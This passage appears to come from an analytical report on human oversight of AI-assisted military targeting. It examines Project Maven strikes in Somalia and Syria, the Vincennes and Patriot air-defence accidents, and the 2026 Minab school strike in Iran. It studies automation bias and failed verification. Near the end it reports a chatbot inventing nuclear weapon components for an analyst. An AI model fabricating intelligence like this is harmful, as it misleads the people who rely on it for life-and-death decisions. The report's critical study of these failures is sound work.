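Most of the increase in deaths comes from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

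The higher rate could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had not changed, a gap at least this large between the two periods would still occur perhaps one time in four. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but commanders had other reasons to strike more often.

In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed an Obama-era rule. According to Shabibi, the rule required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore covered about nine of the 24 months before Maven arrived and all of the 24 months after. Strikes were also already rising. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, an archived report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism,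 counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last few weeks of that year.

According to Shabibi, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. So decisions became more decentralised at about the same time as the software arrived and the rules loosened. Any of these three changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

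Maven may also have done very little in the early part of the second period. Its first markings in Somalia were so distracting that analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent somebody who knew the analysts' work to sit with them and encourage them to try again. The breakthrough came when the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, but Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky" for years. While analysts had it switched off, it could neither cause nor prevent a strike. Shabibi also concludes, correctly, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion carries less weight because a trial of barely used software would not be expected to produce such evidence.

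### Who counts the dead in Somalia

The counts are uncertain. Kenya also bombed Somalia in these years. Horn Diplomat describes a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017. The UN classed only 14 of them as supported by the United States, while Airwars attributes 64 strikes to American forces over a slightly longer period. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions and from strikes in the last weeks of 2017, but the gap still weakens any comparison that depends on the figure of 64.

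Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an older summary of nearly 19 years of American strikes, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from incidents with at least fair evidence, and 244 to 407 if all local allegations are included. Shabibi's two minimums add up to 104 for just four years, which is more than 91, so the new comparison probably includes reports that Airwars had graded as weaker. Including them is fine if both periods are treated alike, but a rise in reporting could then look like a rise in deaths.

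American forces had confirmed five civilian deaths over those 19 years, which is almost certainly too low. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. Readers who reject Airwars' figures have no reliable official series to use instead.

### The car near Barisha

A single strike can show more about how the software affected a decision. The vehicle that Maven spotted during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, described earlier, was heading south through the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, 300 metres away. The survivor of the helicopter attack, Barakat, aged 35, said his two friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press.

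The commander's decision is understandable, but harder to judge. An unknown car near a raid may carry gunmen or a bomb, and at 40 kilometres an hour it would cover 300 metres in 27 seconds. A detector that finds a car nobody has noticed could save the soldiers' lives. Here, if Barakat's account is right, it led them to labourers whom they would otherwise probably have ignored, and so made possible a worse mistake than missing the car.

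Several important facts are not public: what label Maven put on the car, whether it gave a score, how many seconds passed before the commander acted, and whether anybody looked at the video in between. If a person studied the video for a minute and saw what looked like weapons, the software did little more than point a camera. If the commander acted on the detection alone, his approval was close to the rubber stamp that the ICRC warns about.

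Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, so for seven years anyone studying AI and civilian harm would have counted this as an ordinary strike. The military rejected Barakat's claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the review's results, according to Shabibi.

### What the strike records would show

Officials have very rarely confirmed that a particular strike both used Maven and harmed a civilian. Airwars describes one case, in which US Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said publicly in February 2024 that Maven had helped to identify targets for earlier American strikes in Iraq. Local reports said up to three civilians were killed, and the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty after a review. It is not publicly known whether Maven misidentified the target or correctly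 showed a building that had a civilian inside.

Investigation files can reveal problems that totals of strikes and deaths cannot. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry, published by The Intercept, into a 2018 drone strike in Somalia. The inquiry acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that staff had followed standard procedures. If so, following those procedures more carefully would not have saved the woman and child, and the procedures themselves needed changing.

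The Iran campaign has enough strikes for comparisons between large groups. Reliably distinguishing a 14% risk of civilian harm from a 20% risk takes about 600 strikes in each group, which is many years' worth in Somalia but a few days' worth in Iran. But if Maven supported almost every strike, there is no comparison group without it. Researchers would have to compare different uses of the software, such as strikes on targets it found during the war and strikes on targets from old records that it only displayed. They would need to know when somebody last looked at each place, how long the reviewer spent and what investigators found afterwards. Much of this information probably exists already, since people told Manson that such systems tag every piece of data. The military could release it after a delay, with locations removed.

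Rejected proposals matter as much as strikes for assessing human review. If reviewers at one headquarters rejected 200 of 1,000 proposals and reviewers at another, which had better software, rejected none, the two headquarters' strikes might look equally accurate in a casualty count. Only the full list of proposals would show which reviewers were finding errors.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks checking results matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He told O'Connor that without such checks, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse". He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

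The US military is releasing less information about civilian harm in some places. It has admitted its largest incidents of civilian harm in years but has still not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, reported 63 strikes there in 2019, the last year of Shabibi's comparison, and 124 in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*). By 1 December 2026, it had carried out at least 104 more that year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). In 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so researchers will have even less information than Shabibi had to judge whether the current software works better than the 2017 version.

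## Two earlier accidents with automated air defence

Armed forces have published far more about two old accidents with air-defence systems than about any strike made with Maven. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's computer held largely correct data about the plane. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries trusted incorrect information from their computers and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

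### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and shows their speed and altitude but can't tell an airliner from a fighter. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. According to the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one of the ship's guns had failed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

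Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft used the same airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About three minutes after takeoff, the ship's identification supervisor announced a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code came from *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which a ship or battery sends a radio signal and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically.

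The answer probably came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen, but a separate IFF display kept collecting answers from around the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far. Aegis recorded only the airliner's ordinary code.

At 10:21 the crew of the Vincennes told the admiral in charge of American forces in the Gulf that they would shoot at an F-14 unless it turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he couldn't independently check the identification. At about the same time, an officer who had seen the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and said it might be commercial. Captain Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

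The aircraft didn't answer the warnings. Its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the wording didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant. Rogers held his fire at 20 nautical miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. At about 15 miles, a console operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was yelling. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05.

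| | Aegis data around launch | The ship's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF code | Ordinary code only | Ordinary code and a military one |

The inquiry traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading, taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. That reading doesn't explain the reports of a descent before the launch. The operator may have misread his display, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief.

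### A check that needed only a glance

Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats, and General Crist, who led US Central Command, estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide. But the officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a display in front of him. He relayed the reports of a descent without checking the display because he trusted the people making them.

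Crist thought the last of these reports "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and nobody can double-check everything in a battle. The inquiry thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. The inquiry's view seems more likely than Crowe's, because Rogers had already held his fire once when the evidence was incomplete.

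On the Vincennes, the computer's data changed as other people relayed it to the captain. Nobody on board considered the data and decided to reject it, so the accident differs from the algorithm aversion that experiments measure.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the region every week. Ships' crews presumably recognised most of these without challenging them, so the challenges were a poor guide to how common airliners were.

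Another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew identified the aircraft as an airliner and recalled telling their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Rogers didn't include either judgement among the facts he recalled weighing, although the Vincennes had just received orders to take control of the Sides. A short radio call could have given him a second opinion from a crew that wasn't in a gunfight.

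The crew's version might have become the official one without the ship's data tapes. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been outside its air corridor, diving and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes contradicted all three claims, but investigators couldn't recover from them what Rogers had done at his own console.

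The inquiry recommended showing altitude on the large screens the captain used, which could not display it in real time, and making the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. It also recommended relieving the air adviser of radio duties and training crews with some target drones that flew like airliners. The inquiry took 25 days, so it could propose remedies but not test them. The problem of recognising aircraft persisted. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* describes how an American cruiser shot down an American fighter during a deployment against the Houthis of Yemen that began in 2024. One such accident more than 36 years later doesn't show whether the changes made errors rarer.

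### A Tornado classified as a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, a control van and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything else flies. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the Army at first told crews not to use this mode, but reversed this after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

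On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the descending Tornado met the computer's programmed criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The investigating board thought the criteria should have described the weapons Iraq was known to have.

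IFF should have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder didn't respond. The board's best explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped.

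The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider air picture, in which they might have recognised the Tornado as a returning friendly aircraft.

The board says the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which would include the missile's flight. Hawley (2007) mentions less than ten seconds in passing in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The board's estimate is probably the best, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

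According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed but criticised the rules.

### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to "ready".

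In April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at once. Its missile turned on its seeker to look for the target and found a US Navy F/A-18.

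The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement would have been weak evidence of a missile if the same interference had misled all three. The human check also failed, because the officer who controlled it didn't realise that the order to get ready was in effect an order to fire.

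An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Investigators are prone to it because they start from a disaster and know which of many signals mattered.

### Two wrong shots in eleven

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. It judged the missile defence a substantial success and found that at least eight of the nine engagements clearly worked.

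The same figures show why a very reliable system can still be dangerous. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in every 20,000 flights. But American units made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18% of the total. As with the labelled vehicles in the earlier Bayes example, a low error rate produced a large share of wrong shots because nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

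The board found three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems didn't share and match their tracks nearly as well as people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

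### Boredom, drills and misplaced trust

In 2004 General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could become vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". Hawley concluded that the failure began years before the war. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that information didn't reach operator training. Crews practised "rote drills" and learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".

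Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and an officer on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything. The prediction is impressive, although a psychologist who has spent decades studying human error is likely to look for it. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training, but it also heard from the Army's investigators, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

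The board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley supported this in 2007, but by 2017 he doubted that people could reliably supervise a complex automated system. Watching a machine that is nearly always right is hard work, and operators who rarely do the task themselves are slow to take over when it fails. Hawley still wants a high level of automation against large missile attacks, which could overwhelm human operators.

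This goes further than the laboratory work on automation bias, in which participants stay alert for an hour or so and expect to make decisions. It also suggests that better software may make reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors, partly because they get less practice.

### What the Army changed

After the second accident, the US Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its controllers. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more Iraqi missiles came either, so nobody learned whether approval would have arrived in time to stop one. Hawley thinks approval would often come too late, but the restriction was still in place in 2017.

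The British board's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. These remedies are attractive because they don't depend on anyone staying vigilant.

The US Army revised Patriot's software and added a coordination centre at battalion level, so that two people in a van would no longer decide alone. But when the new software was tested in 2006, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The soldiers had been poorly trained, so the mistakes may have come from the software, the training or both. By 2017 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, and trainees practised questioning its classifications. But training was not much longer than before, soldiers still moved to other jobs before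 they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

### Deciding without the full picture

The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to decide but few of the advantages that make local decisions better. They had no special knowledge of the target, which they saw only as a symbol on a screen. The British board thought a fuller air picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

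A link to headquarters does not by itself prevent such mistakes. The captain of the Vincennes had an admiral's approval to fire, and a battalion command post gave the order that led to the loss of the F/A-18. Neither the admiral nor the command post had better evidence about the target than the unit that fired.

A unit that may lose its communications link can also operate under stricter rules. Criteria limited to Iraq's known missiles might have saved the Tornado even without a working radio or transponder. Investigators could identify this fix because programmers had written down Patriot's criteria. A modern vision model learns from examples and has no such list to correct, so its developers would have to find the error by testing.

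Waiting might have saved the Tornado too, since the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the Patriot crew while they waited. Staff who pick buildings from a target list rarely face that risk when they wait.

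## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was a fixed building on a target list, and the United States had chosen the date and could check the list beforehand. Nobody in the chain had to decide within a minute, as the Patriot crews did. Minab is therefore a useful case for studying what, besides haste, lets an error through. But the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in September, and most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from anonymous officials.

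### The morning of the strike

The news agency AP reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably inside when word came that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40. Teachers phoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He heard the explosions ten minutes later.

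A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council published its findings in September. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission placed the strike between 10:30 and 11:30 and found seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Two missiles hit the school. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missiles worked as designed, and the mistake was in what someone believed the building was.

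Counts of the dead differ slightly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives 157, including 123 children, and other coverage of the UN report often repeats this figure. It matches the list of names compiled by Airwars, which puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The UN mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes that day, 22 of them in another town, so its total for Minab seems to be at least 156. Minab's prosecutor also gave 156, and Iranian state media reported 168.

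The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike. Weapons specialists identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States fired in this war. Shalev reports that Admiral Cooper conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the UN mission also attributed the strike to the United States and called it a war crime. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the mission's legal reasoning.

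### The record that nobody corrected

The school building once belonged to the naval base. Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to AP. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and shows an outdoor play area by 2017. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting and adds a 2018 image of brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. The UN mission called it "clearly identifiable" (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026). This is the best-established part of the story because anyone can check the images.

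In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded remarks about them in an intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the database staff use to build target lists, so the strike's planners never saw the remarks. Bloomberg reported this in June, and The Decoder attributes the same story to the Los Angeles Times, but the two are probably one piece of reporting. An unnamed US official gave AP a similar account but said the analyst had identified the building as a school, whereas Torpey mentions only remarks about changes. The difference matters because identifying the building as a school should have taken it off the list at once, while a remark about new walls, for example, would have been a reason to look again.

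The Decoder also reports that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. In the mid-2010s some American target data for Syria were already 10 or 20 years old, so this kind of error is older than Maven and could have happened without it.

Old imagery may not explain much about the strike, though it is part of the usual explanation. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, when the pitch and playground markings had been visible for at least a year. Unless the military's image was less clear than the commercial one or older than reported, somebody could have recognised the school in it, and the problem was that nobody compared the image with the label.

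Central Command built the target package from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Newswav, which cites the New York Times. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, notes that officers who receive old data are supposed to check them against newer imagery from the NGA. It also gives a possible reason why the data were out of date. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. President Trump then made the navy a main target of the war, a change that can be made much faster than analysts can update hundreds of neglected files.

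### Warnings that commanders set aside

Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN in July, alleges that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's unnamed sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

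If that is true, the commanders made a choice, and automation bias is a poor description of it. The choice may have been easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of the first 1,000 records carried a warning about their age and that ten of the 1,000 buildings had passed into civilian use. Even if all ten had warnings, only one warning in 60 would point to a real error. Commanders who have seen dozens of harmless warnings will probably ignore the next one. But a building stays where it is, so the remedy for an old record is to look at the building again, which is a much smaller step than cancelling the strike.

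Nobody outside the military can say whether staff rechecked this target. The Decoder describes formal vetting of the underlying intelligence as optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether formal vetting began for this target.

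Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a further check, normally done 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in which people review the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can request software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This procedure suits targets that already look doubtful. At Minab, the record and its coordinates matched, so a reviewer who saw nothing else had little reason to request the comparison that would have revealed the new walls.

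### People, or Maven?

In March, Albergotti's sources, former military officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed people for the mistake. They said analysts had missed the changes in the images and the public information about the school, or had failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The New York Times (2026) reported in the same month that investigators were examining whether AI or other data software was to blame. It also reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest.

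According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's September account, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much trust in Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey says it is unclear why they did.

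The two accounts agree about where the error began but differ over why nobody caught it later. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to explain the later failure because they spoke after months of interviews with those involved, though they may also have had reasons to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir has an interest in avoiding that blame. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data.

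Palantir may well be right about its contractual duties. Maven could have worked as its makers promised and still have made the error harder to catch, if staff thought it checked for something it did not. That belief could have spread easily. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, and they were as well placed to encourage such a misunderstanding as to correct it.

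The officials in Bloomberg's report mainly describe an omission error, in which staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. There may also have been a commission error. Maven's recommendation was based on the old record, so it would have been the same whether the building was a barracks or a school. Its likelihood ratio under Bayes's rule was therefore 1, meaning that it added no evidence to the record. An officer who treated the database listing and Maven's recommendation as separate reasons to strike would have counted the same evidence twice.

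The software may have made no difference. A staff working from paper files could have struck the same building, relying on the same entry. To show that Maven mattered, the inquiry would need evidence that somebody skipped a check because of it.

### The missing civilian-harm staff

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also described deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Their number across the Defense Department had fallen by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

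AP links the cuts to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in 2022. Michigan Public (2026) had reported the reduction in March, along with a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault. Wes Bryant, who led the office's civilian harm assessments, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating the no-strike lists.

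Ten people spending ten minutes on each target could have reviewed 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed 14 twelve-hour shifts. This assumes the team would have examined every target, but nobody has said that this was its job before the cuts. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he was still at the Pentagon. The school had been plainly visible since about 2017, and the office had not added it to the list, or at least not in a way that reached the planners. So the cuts removed people who might have found the error, but they did not cause it. Bryant worked in the office that Hegseth cut and has reason to stress its importance, though his remark about the list also reflects badly on the Pentagon during his time there.

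### Which conditions of oversight failed

The need for information from outside the machine is the most clearly unmet of the four conditions set out at the start. A website, a public map, a playground in a satellite picture and an American analyst's own remarks all provided independent evidence, but apparently none of it reached the person who approved the strike.

If the officials cited by Bloomberg are right, the officers also did not know a basic limit of the system. They needed a one-sentence warning, "Maven does not check whether a record is still true", and somebody to make sure they had read it. They could have understood that warning without knowing an error rate or how the software worked.

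The commanders had the authority to refuse. According to CNN, they also had a warning but chose speed. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, which made it awkward to send targets back. Junior staff may have objected and been overruled, or may never have known enough to object. These possibilities call for different remedies, and only the inquiry's interviews could establish which is true.

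Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day reduced the time for additional confirmation. Maven had also cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. But slower work alone would probably not have saved the school, because the entry stayed wrong for about seven years after the analyst's remarks, even though staff reviewed the building several times.

A brief check against a different source would very likely have been enough. At ten minutes per target, instead of the hour assumed earlier, 20 people could have compared the whole first-day list with recent pictures and a public map in a little over eight hours. A live view might also have helped by showing parents arriving to collect their children, but flying a drone over an Iranian naval base on the first morning of a war might have been impossible.

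If the unnamed sources are right, haste did harm at Minab mainly by giving commanders a reason to skip the step that would have brought in new evidence. This fits what the experiments suggested about people who can't check for themselves. An order to "take more time" would therefore be a weak response unless it specified what to do with the time.

### What the military has not released

The UN mission had no access to inside information about the American decision. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's view that failed verification and outdated intelligence were "the most likely explanation", which the mission took from civil society organisations. Its work is good evidence about the missiles and the victims, but it is therefore weak evidence about what happened at Central Command.

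Most of the missing answers should be in military records.

| Open question | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the 2019 analyst write "school" or only describe changes? | The analyst's remarks |
| Did Maven's users see the age of the record and the warnings that CNN reported? | A copy of the target's page as it looked in February |
| Did staff start formal vetting? | The vetting request, if there was one |
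| What did the last reviewer open, and for how long? | Activity logs, if Maven keeps them |
| Did anybody object? | The inquiry's interviews |

The second row matters most for judging the software. CNN describes commanders who bypassed warnings, while Bloomberg describes users who relied on warnings that did not appear. Both accounts can be true if they describe different people, or if the warnings were in the source databases but Maven did not display them. In the second case, analysts who used Maven for its convenience would have missed a warning that they would have seen by opening the old database directly.

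An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command, whose own decisions are in question, then held on to it. One US official told CNN that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible, but the military has worked faster before. The inquiry into the Vincennes took 25 days, and the Pentagon explained a mistaken 2021 drone strike in Kabul in less than a month.

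Cohen's sources also said that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not done the detailed review it usually does after a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. Only a handful of officers could see the interview findings, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. This may be the most harmful effect of the secrecy, because other old records could have contained the same kind of error.

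In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. In September, the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) used the evidence then available to assess the strike's legality in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

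### Software that checks the old files

Palantir has since added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. Some users had thought Maven already did something close to this. The new features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. The Pentagon has also announced a programme for AI agents, which The Decoder presents as a step towards the automatic cross-checks that some targeting experts want. By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

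These checks address the right problem. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 buildings were now in civilian use. Software that compared every record with public maps and recent images might find seven of the ten and wrongly flag 20 others. Staff would then have 27 targets to review, about a quarter of them real errors, instead of 600 warnings that were nearly all harmless. Three people could split the list and spend an hour on each target in a single shift.

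The danger lies in the three buildings the software missed. In February it was wrong to assume that Maven would flag a stale record. It now flags some, which makes the assumption more tempting. If reviewers working alone catch 50 out of 100 such buildings, software that finds 70 would cut the number missed from 50 to 30, even if people stopped checking everything it did not flag. If they kept checking as carefully as before, and their errors were unrelated to the software's, only 15 would be missed. But if reviewers had been catching 80 on their own, relying on the software alone would raise the number missed from 20 to 30. Whether the new features help therefore depends on how good the human checking was, and the Pentagon has published no figure for that. The phrase "some anomalies" also does not indicate how many the features missed.

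Language models also make errors. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. A model that checks target files could similarly invent a reason to trust a file. An enemy could also try to fool the check by listing a barracks as a school on a public map. For both reasons, it seems safer to use such software to raise doubts about a target than to remove them.

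If CNN's sources are right that commanders went ahead despite warnings, a better warning may not help much. A flag that blocked a strike until a named officer had looked at a recent picture would be harder to bypass than a note in a database. The publicly reported changes concern the software and don't include a rule making vetting compulsory or the return of the nine people who left Central Command's civilian-harm team.

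## What laws and military orders require of the person who approves

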